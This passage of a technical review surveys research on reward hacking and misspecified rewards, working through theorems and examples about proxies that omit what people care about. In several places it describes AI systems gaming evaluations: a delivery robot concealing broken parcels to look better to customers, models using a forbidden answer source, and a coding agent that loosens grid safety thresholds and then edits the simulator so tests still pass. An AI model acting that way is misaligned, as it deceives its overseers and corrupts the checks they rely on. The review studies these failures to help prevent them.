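$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_v) = \left[J_{\text{vis}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{vis}}(\pi_v)\right] + \left[J_{\text{hid}}(\pi^*) - J_{\text{hid}}(\pi_v)\right].$$

The first bracket can't be positive, because no policy has a higher visible value than $\pi_v$. The second can't exceed the range of the hidden part over all policies, so

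$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_v) \;\le\; \max_\pi J_{\text{hid}}(\pi) - \min_\pi J_{\text{hid}}(\pi).$$

Suppose the robot can drive in three ways.

| Policy | Visible value | Hidden value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −9 | 1 |
| Moderate | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Slow | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The robot drives fast and loses 8 − 1 = 7, while the bound is 0 − (−9) = 9. The loss is 2 below the bound because moderate driving has 2 points less visible value than fast driving.

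The company needs only a limit on the hidden part to use the bound. If a trip can break at most two vases, at a penalty of 30 each, ignoring breakages loses at most 60 in reward per trip. But small amounts add up in long tasks. If a hidden reward varies by at most 1 per step, its discounted total can have a range of 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. When components compete for limited resources, the range may be unbounded.

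Leaving out a component does no harm if the hidden part of the reward is the same for every policy. At the fork between the cobbled street and the smooth road, the expected number of parcels delivered is three either way, so the robot would still choose correctly if the company stopped reporting parcels. It also does no harm if policies have the same ranking under the hidden part as under the visible part, because adding the hidden part can't change the order.

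Leaving out the hidden part does no harm even if the two parts agree only on the best policy, provided the learner finds that policy. Suppose the hidden values in the table were 0, −9 and −2 for fast, moderate and slow driving, which would make the totals 10, −1 and 3. Fast driving would then be best on both parts. But a robot that learned to drive moderately instead of slowly would raise its visible value from 5 to 8 while its total fell from 3 to −1. If training stopped there, the company would be worse off than before.

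### When a higher proxy never means a lower total

Learning algorithms often fail to reach the best policy, so *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a stricter standard. It calls a proxy reward and the true reward unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, and hackable otherwise.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair. Any improvement in the proxy adds at least 1 to the true reward, and a change in the kitchen can subtract at most 1, so the true reward cannot fall. If the proxy also leaves out the bedroom, switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to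 1.

This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. With only the kitchen left out, compare these two policies:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Clean the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen always | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Randomness makes the difference in the proxy as small as we like, while the kitchen is still worth 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Over all stochastic policies, if neither reward is constant, the pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies identically. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of its visit counts, the discounted number of times it expects to take each action in each state:

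$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a).$$

Each reward function has a direction of steepest increase in the space of visit counts. If two reward functions have different directions, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. Small changes to a policy's action probabilities can produce a step in any direction that the environment allows.

Leaving out a hidden component does no harm only if $J_{\text{hid}}$ equals a constant plus a fixed multiple of $J_{\text{vis}}$ for every policy. If the company pays 10 per parcel and each parcel always causes tyre wear worth 3, leaving out the wear is safe because the total is 7 per parcel. If the wear also depends on the route, ranking policies by the visible reward will put some pair in the wrong order.

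The theorem still holds even if we consider only policies within any fixed distance of the best proxy value, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because each set contains policies that can change slightly in any direction and stay in the set.

Skalse and colleagues show that a finite set of policies always has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. They gradually change the true reward until it reverses the order of two policies. Just before the first reversal, the changed reward must rank some policies as equal. At that point, it differs from the true reward but doesn't reverse the order of any two policies. The result applies to the set of all deterministic policies, which is finite in their setting.

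*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition, missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, every reward rises, falls or stays constant, so a reward that is equal at two different points is equal at all of them.

Even with this correction, the theorem shows only that some safe proxy exists, and there may be few of them. In a small problem with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found 12 possible strict rankings of the four deterministic policies. For each ranking, a proxy could give equal value to only one particular pair of policies without becoming constant. The company has no reason to expect leaving out breakages to produce one of these proxies.

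A hackable proxy needn't cause harm in practice. Some of the policy pairs that make a proxy hackable include policies that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Such a policy would have a high true reward and a low proxy reward, but its existence is no reason to worry about the dishwashing reward.

### Staying close to a policy that already works

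A weaker aim is to ensure that training doesn't make the agent worse than some existing policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves such a guarantee for a corrected proxy. The proxy is unhackable relative to just two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is best under it.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in ordinary behaviour. For instance, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. But simulated self-driving cars that they trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps to a motorway, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars waiting behind them never got on.

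Under one definition, reward hacking occurs when a proxy is positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits, but optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy earns.

Let $g$ be a new policy's gain in average true reward over the base policy, and $\tilde g$ its gain in average proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. On the same scale, we can write the proxy reward as $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder $u$, which is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy. The new policy may raise the average of $u$ by visiting different situations, but by no more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where

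$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_b(s,a)} - 1.$$

Here $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ and $\mu_b(s,a)$ are the discounted shares of time that the new policy and the base policy spend taking action $a$ in state $s$. Subtracting the largest possible contribution of $u$ and dividing by $r$ gives Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee:

$$g \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

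Suppose that under the base policy the breakage penalty is uncorrelated with the visible rewards, and its standard deviation is three quarters that of their sum, the proxy. The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is then 0.8. If a new policy raises the proxy by 0.4 standard deviations with $\chi^2 = 0.25$, the formula subtracts 0.3, so the true reward rises by at least 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 standard deviations. But if the new policy spends 10% of its time in a situation that the base policy visits 0.1% of the time, $\chi^2$ is at least 9.8, and the proxy would have to rise by about 1.9 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any gain.

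Laidlaw and colleagues turn this into a training method by maximising the proxy minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Developers of language models commonly penalise changes in action probabilities instead. In tasks with many steps, small changes in those probabilities can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step had action probabilities close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range.

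The table gives the median true reward over five runs in three simulations. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, and the glucose proxy put the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
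| Trained on the proxy with the $\chi^2$ penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all three simulations. Training with it also achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose simulations, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. One likely reason for the smaller improvement is that staying near the base policy keeps political costs from rising much, but the proxy doesn't reward the agent for reducing them.

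The guarantee also covers only policies that stay within the states and actions that the base policy visits. If the base robot never drives on cobbled streets, it may break so little that the proxy and the true reward are almost perfectly correlated, but that correlation doesn't show what would happen on cobbles. There may be no policy with a guaranteed gain above zero. Using the guarantee also requires knowing $r$, which depends on the hidden reward.

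Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by checking the true reward, which designers couldn't do if it were hidden. Liu, Sun and Zheng instead train the policy for the worst of all the true rewards that have correlation $r$ with the proxy. This gives a slightly better guarantee (0.14 instead of 0.125 in the example above). They still have to guess $r$, and the worst reward can be arbitrarily bad where the base policy never goes.

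They also tested the policies against worst-case rewards that used features missing from the proxy, such as political cost. Their general method did almost as well as before. A version that assumed the true reward used only the proxy's features did worse, so it is risky to assume that the list of components is complete.

### Rewards learned without a component

In the cases so far, the visible components have kept their correct weights. They may not when a program learns the reward from people's preferences, because the hidden component still affects those preferences. If customers dislike trips with breakages and the program observes only speed, it will attribute their dislike to speed. The robot may then drive slowly and still put heavy crates on top of vases.

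Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested such an omission in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. They used a known true reward to generate preferences between pairs of attempts, trained a neural network to predict those preferences, and then trained the robot on the network's reward. In one version, the network's input didn't include what happened to the food.

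| Reward used to train the robot | Information about the food | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from preferences | Available to the learned reward | 97% |
| Learned from preferences | Missing from the learned reward | 4% |
| True reward | Missing from the robot's observations | 99% |

The last row shows that the robot could feed the person without seeing the food, but its reward had to depend on the food. When the reward was learned without information about the food, it put too much weight on bringing the spoon close to the mouth, and some weight on a joint angle and two motor commands that had no bearing on the true reward. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

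Complete information is not always enough, despite the 97% result. In another of Tien and colleagues' experiments, the network received every relevant feature, learned from 52,326 comparisons and predicted new preferences with 98% accuracy, but the robot succeeded only 60% of the time. In almost all the training examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward any further movement in that direction, even when it took the spoon behind the person's head.

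### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a system learns a reward from people's judgements of its behaviour. The paper assumes that evaluators see only part of what happened, form beliefs about the rest, and judge the result they expect. Standard training then maximises how good the behaviour looks to the evaluators.

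Suppose an intact parcel is worth 10 to a customer and a broken one is worth −20. If the robot reports a breakage, a quick replacement reduces the loss to 5. The robot can also open an intact parcel to show its contents, which costs 2. A customer who sees a closed parcel thinks there is a 10% chance it is broken, so they value it at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.

| What the robot does | True value | Value as it looks to the customer |
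|---|---|---|
| Leaves an intact parcel closed | 10 | 7 |
| Opens an intact parcel | 8 | 8 |
| Reports a broken parcel | −5 | −5 |
| Leaves a broken parcel closed | −20 | 7 |

The best policy leaves intact parcels closed and reports broken ones. A robot trained on the customers' judgements opens intact parcels and conceals broken ones. Lang and colleagues call the concealment deceptive inflation, because the robot looks better by making customers overestimate the result. They call the opening overjustification, because the robot gives up real value to stop customers from underestimating the result.

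They prove that when evaluators always see the same thing after the same events, these are the only two ways to go wrong. If a policy looks better than the truly best one but is worse, the evaluators' average error must favour it more, so they either overestimate it more or underestimate it less. The reasoning is the same as for the hidden-range bound, with the evaluators' error in place of the hidden component. Li, Liu and colleagues use this relation to bound the true loss by the difference in evaluation error in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026). When they trained three small language models on search tasks and judged only the final answers, the models' use of a forbidden source of answers rose from under 1% to nearly 100%.

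The customers in the table are mistaken because they don't know the robot's policy. Once the robot opens every intact parcel, a closed one is certain to be broken. Lang and colleagues note that judgements would be right on average if evaluators knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, but consider this unrealistic.

Another remedy is to account for the evaluators' limited view when learning the reward. If the program is given what customers believe about the contents of a closed parcel, it can treat the 7 as an average over intact and broken parcels. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases where an assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. Standard training failed in all four, while the corrected version found the best policy in three.

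The fourth case failed because the user's judgements didn't contain enough information. The log of a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so the judgements revealed only an average value for the two. Many different rewards fit that average, including some that favour hiding errors. One of the three successful cases had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success to luck.

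*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this approach further, but it still requires finding out what evaluators believe. Evaluators may also see everything that has happened and misjudge what will follow, which *RLHS* (2025) treats as a separate problem. For example, a customer who sees an intact vase may not foresee that its badly glued handle will come off next week.

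## How optimising an incomplete sum drains what it omits

A delivery company can easily count the parcels its drivers deliver, but nobody records how gently they handle them. If the company starts paying per parcel, its drivers may deliver more and handle each one less carefully. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when an employer should pay for what it can measure and when a flat wage is better.

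Their leading example was a dispute over whether to link teachers' pay to test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

In the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task, $t_1$, and an unmeasured one, $t_2$. The effort benefits the employer by $B(t_1,t_2)$ and costs the worker $C(t_1,t_2)$. Subscripts denote derivatives, so $B_1$ is the benefit of slightly more effort on the first task, and $C_{12}$ measures how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other. The best bonus per unit of measured performance is

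$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)},$$

where $r$ is the worker's aversion to risk and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measurement. The denominator lowers the bonus because noise makes the worker's pay uncertain. The numerator subtracts the value of the unmeasured work that the bonus displaces.

Suppose the worker is indifferent to risk, and an extra unit of effort on either task is worth 1. If each extra hour of deliveries displaces half an hour of careful handling, $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is 0.5 and the best bonus is 0.5. If it displaces almost a full hour, the best bonus is close to zero. If the tasks make each other easier, $C_{12}$ is negative and the best bonus is above 1. The formula applies only if the worker puts some effort into the second task without being paid for it.

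Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be best even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. In their example, a homeowner hires a building contractor and can measure punctuality but not attention to detail. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to spend all their time on it, and a job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing. On a fixed wage, the contractor still willingly does some work and divides it between the two as the homeowner asks.

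That last assumption doesn't hold for an agent that learns only from reward. If its reward were constant, every policy would be equally good and the agent would learn nothing. A language model that already behaves usefully before reinforcement learning is more like the contractor, because weak training on an incomplete reward can leave much of that behaviour in place.

Employers can also split the work, giving one person the easily measured tasks with strong bonuses and another person the rest with weak ones. This requires tasks that can be separated, unlike delivering a parcel and handling it gently, which the same driver has to do.

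### A world with limited resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an agent optimises the measured part indefinitely. It describes the world by $L$ numerical attributes that people care about. The utility $U(s)$ of a state $s$ increases with each attribute. This utility corresponds to the total reward here, although it doesn't have to be a sum.

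Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where $C$ also increases with every attribute. (This $C$ is not the worker's cost above.) Once the robot has used all the resources, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute $i$ has a floor $b_i$, the lowest value it can take.

The designers give the robot a proxy that increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others. The robot then changes the world gradually, by any route, to bring the proxy as close as it can to its highest possible value.

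The first theorem in "Consequences of Misaligned AI" is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy reward omits is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy reward, so the state would not be final.

This needn't be a disaster. The floor may be tolerable, or the gains elsewhere may be worth it. The second theorem gives two conditions under which utility ends up below any level $u$ we choose:

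- Compactness: for every $u$, the states that satisfy the resource limit and have utility of at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the floors. Going far enough in any direction then either exceeds the resources or takes utility below $u$.
- A low enough floor: at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

By compactness, some state has the highest proxy value among those with utility of at least $u$. If an unmentioned attribute is above its floor in that state, the robot could lower it and raise a mentioned one. The resulting state has a higher proxy value than any state with utility of at least $u$, so its own utility must be below $u$. A robot that maximises the proxy therefore ends up with utility below $u$.

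Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. Without compactness, there is some proxy that a robot could maximise while utility kept returning to an acceptable level, however low the floors are.

### A small gain for an unlimited loss

For example, let $x$ be how fast the delivery robot works and $y$ how gently it handles goods, on scales that can go below zero. The resource limit is $e^x + e^y \le 2$, so each additional unit of speed uses about 2.7 times as many resources as the one before. Utility is $x + y$ and the proxy is $x$. The robot starts slow and gentle, using all its resources.

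| Speed ($x$, the proxy) | Gentleness ($y$) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1.73 | 0.60 | −1.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | −1.73 | −1.13 |
| 0.69 | −5 | −4.31 |

At first the company benefits, because the robot was too slow. Utility peaks at (0, 0) and has returned to its starting value by the third row. Between the third and fourth rows, the robot gains 0.09 in speed and loses 3.27 in gentleness. Speed cannot exceed 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, but gentleness can keep falling until it reaches its floor. If that floor were −100, utility would end at about −99.3.

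The example satisfies compactness because neither attribute can exceed 0.693 and, when utility is at least $u$, neither can fall below $u - 0.693$. The hidden-range bound from the previous section still applies, but it guarantees little when the range is as wide as this lower limit allows.

If the floor is higher, so that gentleness can't fall below −1, the robot instead ends at (0.49, −1) with a utility of −0.51. This is better than the −1.13 it started with, but a robot that started at (0, 0) would have lowered the utility.

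### When the floors are not low

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The paper reports that optimising any two attributes eventually makes utility lower than at the start, because the example meets the conditions of the second theorem.

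However, a sum of squares increases with an attribute only while that attribute is non-negative. Lowering diversity from 0 to −1 would use up resources instead of freeing them, so the example fits the model only if the floors are at zero or above. With floors at zero, a system that maximises the sum of two attributes ends with 7.07 of each and a utility of 14.1. The best possible state has 5 of each attribute and a utility of 20, so the loss is at most 5.9. A platform that started with a utility of 12 would gain.

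*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) makes the general objection that the second theorem shows only what would happen if a floor were low enough. In one example, utility is $x + y$, the proxy is $x$, both floors are zero, and the limit is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Optimisation ends near (4.25, 0), where utility is about 4.25. This is slightly better than a start at (2, 2), where utility is 4, and clearly worse than a start at (3, 3), where it is 6.

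Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit, even though proxies can fail in the same way for these functions. Passing the utility in this example through an S-shaped curve that keeps it between 0 and 1 violates the condition, but the ranking of states doesn't change and the robot still ends in the same corner.

Neth suggests looking at the best states instead. If none of them has all its unmentioned attributes at their floors, the first theorem implies that optimising the proxy can't lead to any of them. This condition is much easier to meet than compactness with a low floor, but it supports a weaker conclusion, since missing the best states doesn't mean ending up worse off than before.

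A proxy that includes every attribute people care about can still cause harm. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers proxies that increase with each of these attributes but trade them off differently than people would. Optimising such a proxy leads to an efficient state, where no attribute can rise without another falling. But if an efficient state has very low utility, some proxy of this kind leads there. For example, a restaurant's agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could still end up serving as many meals as possible to customers who hate them.

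Cross and colleagues prove this for any bounded set of possible states. They note that they show only that harmful proxies exist and do not estimate how likely training is to produce one.

### What the remedies assume

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose three remedies. They assume compactness and smooth functions. They also assume that each additional unit of an attribute adds no more utility than the previous one and requires at least as many resources.

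The simplest remedy is to hold all the unmentioned attributes fixed. If the proxy also values the mentioned attributes correctly at the current levels of the others, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. In the worked example, though, a robot that had to keep gentleness at 0.60 couldn't speed up at all, because it has no spare resources. A real robot would also have to hold fixed many attributes that nobody has written down.

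The second remedy is to update the proxy often. At regular intervals, a person checks the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or turns it off. Frequent checks are not enough on their own, because a wasteful robot might destroy much of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first check. With the worst possible robot, the best choice is to turn it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers unmentioned attributes only to free resources for the mentioned ones.

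The person should then choose the attributes that matter most at present. The measure for this is an attribute's sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it:

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}.$$

At the start of the worked example, the sensitivity is 5.6 for speed and 0.55 for gentleness, so speed is the right proxy. At (0, 0) both sensitivities are 1, and the person should stop the robot. If the robot continued to the third row, the sensitivity would be 0.55 for speed and 5.6 for gentleness, so gentleness would be the right proxy.

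Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an efficient robot whose proxy consists of the most sensitive attributes increases utility as long as the world stays close enough to its current state. The robot must therefore change the world only slightly between updates. If it got from the first row of the table to the last before the next update, the company would already have lost 3.18. Progress may also stop before the best state, because with room for $J$ attributes in the proxy, the guarantee ends once the $J+1$ most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

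Combining the two ideas removes that last limitation. At each update, the person names only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds all the others fixed. Utility converges to its maximum because the robot can keep increasing utility until all attributes are equally sensitive.

To use either version, the person has to compare the sensitivities of all the attributes, including those left out of the current proxy. Both versions therefore help when the full list is too long or complicated to write into one reward, but not when nobody has thought of breakages. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the robot must also let people change its proxy.

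### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's ideas to trained AI systems. They argue that, whatever the training method, any optimised agent will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation doesn't cover.

An output has $N$ qualities, of which the evaluation covers the first $K$. The designers give quality $i$ a weight of $w_i$ and the evaluation gives it $r_i$. The agent divides a limited amount of effort as if the weights were

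$$
\tilde w_i =
\begin{cases}
\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers quality } i,\\
(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not.}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $\lambda$ measures, from 0 to 1, how much the evaluation rather than the designers' own goals determines the agent's behaviour. Effort has diminishing returns.

Suppose two qualities matter equally, but the evaluation covers only the first. Let all weights be 1, let $\lambda$ be 0.5, and let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent then weights the first quality by 1 and the second by 0.5. With 100 units of effort, it spends 80 on the first and 20 on the second, for a total quality of 13.4. Spending 50 on each would be best, giving 14.1.

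Wang and Huang want premises that no alignment researcher would deny. Three of the four behind this result nearly meet that standard: outputs have several qualities, effort is limited, and training affects behaviour. The fourth is finite evaluation, which they define as reporting fewer numbers than there are qualities. But their choice of weights relies on a stronger assumption, that the evaluation misses some qualities entirely. In the example, a judge who reported only the sum of the two qualities would meet their definition of finite evaluation, yet the agent would still divide its effort perfectly.

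The distortion depends on whether each quality affects the score with the right weight, not on how many numbers the evaluation reports. Wang and Huang answer a similar objection by saying that a single score can guide the agent in only one direction, but if the score is the true total, that is the direction the designers want.

The result also compares the agent with an ideal agent that has the same amount of effort, rather than with the situation before training. If the agent in the example had 200 units of effort, it would divide them just as badly and still reach a total of 19.0. No quality in this model can fall without limit, because a quality that gets no effort stays at zero.

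A further argument concerns agents that use software tools. Each tool adds a quality, namely whether the agent uses it correctly, and some pairs of tools add another, such as whether one tool's output suits the next. If a share $\alpha$ of the pairs interact, $T$ tools produce at least

$$T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

qualities. With $\alpha = 0.2$, that makes 19 qualities for 10 tools and 1,090 for 100 tools. An evaluation that covers one quality per tool would cover 53% of them in the first case and 9% in the second. The share falls towards zero whenever spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools.

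Wang and Huang's model doesn't support their conclusion that the distortion must eventually exceed that of any system with a fixed share of uncovered qualities. If the evaluation covered neither quality in the example, the weights would be 0.5 and 0.5, and the agent would divide its effort perfectly. If it covered one of 100 equally important qualities instead of one of two, the loss would fall from 5.1% to 0.5%, because nearly all the qualities would be weighted equally. More tools may well make agents harder to evaluate, but the number of uncovered qualities isn't a measure of the loss.

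### Objectives fixed in advance

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable agent will tend to cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. In their example, a coding agent runs the software for an energy grid and gets a reward for keeping outages low and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass.

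An agent that knows nothing about its environment, such as an untrained neural network, achieves little but leaves the grid working. A highly capable agent that pursues an arbitrary objective could rearrange the world in ways that have almost no value to anyone. A catastrophe is a result whose value is below some threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between the values of these two outcomes.

The main theorem gives the least information about the designers' true reward that the proxy must contain to avoid a catastrophe:

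$$\text{information} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\, D(V^\dagger \,\|\, v).$$

Here $v$ is the average value of optimising the best arbitrary objective, plus half a standard deviation. $D$ measures, in bits, how much a coin with probability $V^\dagger$ of landing heads differs from one with probability $v$. $p$ is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If $p$ is small, most good outcomes turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to identify about $1/p$ good outcomes to provide enough alternatives.

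How demanding this is depends heavily on the numbers. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $v = 0.01$ and $p$ at one in a million, the limit is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is smaller than many photo files. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive amounts of information by supposing that specifying one outcome could take terabytes. $D$ would be that large only if $v$ had trillions of zeros after the decimal point.

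The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. With a weighted sum of components, by contrast, a robot can apply the penalty for one broken vase to every trip on which a vase breaks. A second version of the theorem lets similar outcomes share a value, but the values of different groups must still be unrelated. Little therefore follows from either version about a sum that is correct except for one missing component. Marklund and colleagues leave other ways of generalising between outcomes to future work, though they doubt that generalisation would solve the problem.

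Two further premises are that the designers fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and that the agent then optimises it fully. Marklund and colleagues expect that asking people for feedback during operation would work better than fixing the objective at the start. They also acknowledge that developers often stop training early and then deploy a system that no longer learns. Such a system isn't explicitly optimising an objective when people use it, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when it would be safe.

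### Optimising only so far

Developers can object that all these disasters happen at the end of a process that real training never completes. In the worked example, stopping before the third row leaves the company better off than at the start. Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result. However little information a proxy may contain, there is some proxy that, with some limited amount of optimisation, does better than acting in ignorance, provided that some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. The theorem doesn't identify the proxy or the right amount of optimisation.

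Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, offer more practical guidance for rewards learned from people's preferences. In their model, the gain in true reward over the original policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{d,\ \log(1+2qM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, and $q$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The number $d$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the policy from the original. Allowing $d$ to grow beyond the logarithm can't raise this limit and risks exploiting errors in the learned reward. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the data's part of the limit by only about 40%.

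To test this, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. A formula of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

Their rule deals with a learned reward that is inaccurate because the learner has seen too few comparisons. In the experiment, the judge compared responses using the true reward. If judges can't see breakages, more comparisons won't add breakages to the learned reward, but the rule would still permit more optimisation as the data grew.

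Choosing when to stop also requires some information about what the proxy leaves out. In the worked example, further gains in speed start to do harm at (0, 0), but speed rises steadily from −1.73 to 0.69 with no change at that point. To find it, someone has to check how gently the robot is handling the goods.

A system that falls short of its objective does not necessarily behave like one that stopped optimising early. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that trained systems fail to satisfy even the objective their developers wrote down, which is at best a proxy. It treats errors from limited training data as a second source of misspecification. A robot might therefore become rougher without becoming faster, and lose utility before gaining much on the proxy.

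Cross and colleagues recommend research on designs that limit optimisation directly, such as quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of possible actions instead of always taking the top one. Suppose the robot picks from the top 10% of its ordinary plans, in proportion to how often it would ordinarily choose each one. No plan then becomes more than ten times as likely as before. If the robot would ordinarily break a vase on one trip in 1,000, it now does so on at most one in 100, even though nobody has told it about vases.

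## What happened when language models were trained on incomplete checklists

The rubric that scores a language model's answers can leave things out, just as the delivery company's reward left out breakages. Developers use rubrics for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check whether an answer is right. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the available weight that the answer earns:

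$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that criterion $k$ holds for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and 0 otherwise. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so an answer earns that weight by avoiding the fault.

Suppose a user asks how to treat a mild sunburn. The rubric gives 5 points for suggesting cool compresses, 3 for suggesting water, 4 for explaining when to see a doctor, and −3 for recommending butter. An answer that omits water but is right on every other criterion scores 12/15 = 0.8. An answer that meets every criterion scores 1, even if it is 2,000 words long and includes a false claim about sunscreen.

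Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a limit on how far unwritten criteria can throw off a single training update. Let $u_{\text{full}}$ be the average update if the reward included every criterion that matters, and $u_{\text{written}}$ the average update with only the written ones. Then

$$\lVert u_{\text{full}} - u_{\text{written}} \rVert \;\le\; \lVert w_{\text{unwritten}} \rVert_1\, \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \rVert^2}.$$

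The first factor on the right is the total size of the weights on the unwritten criteria. The second measures how sensitive the model's answers are to small changes in its parameters $\theta$. Writing down a missing criterion tightens the limit in proportion to that criterion's weight. But errors that push in the same direction, such as towards longer answers, can add up over hundreds of updates.

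### Separating the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric

When training raises a rubric score, the answers may be better, the judge may be giving credit by mistake, or the answers may be getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a study designed to distinguish these possibilities.

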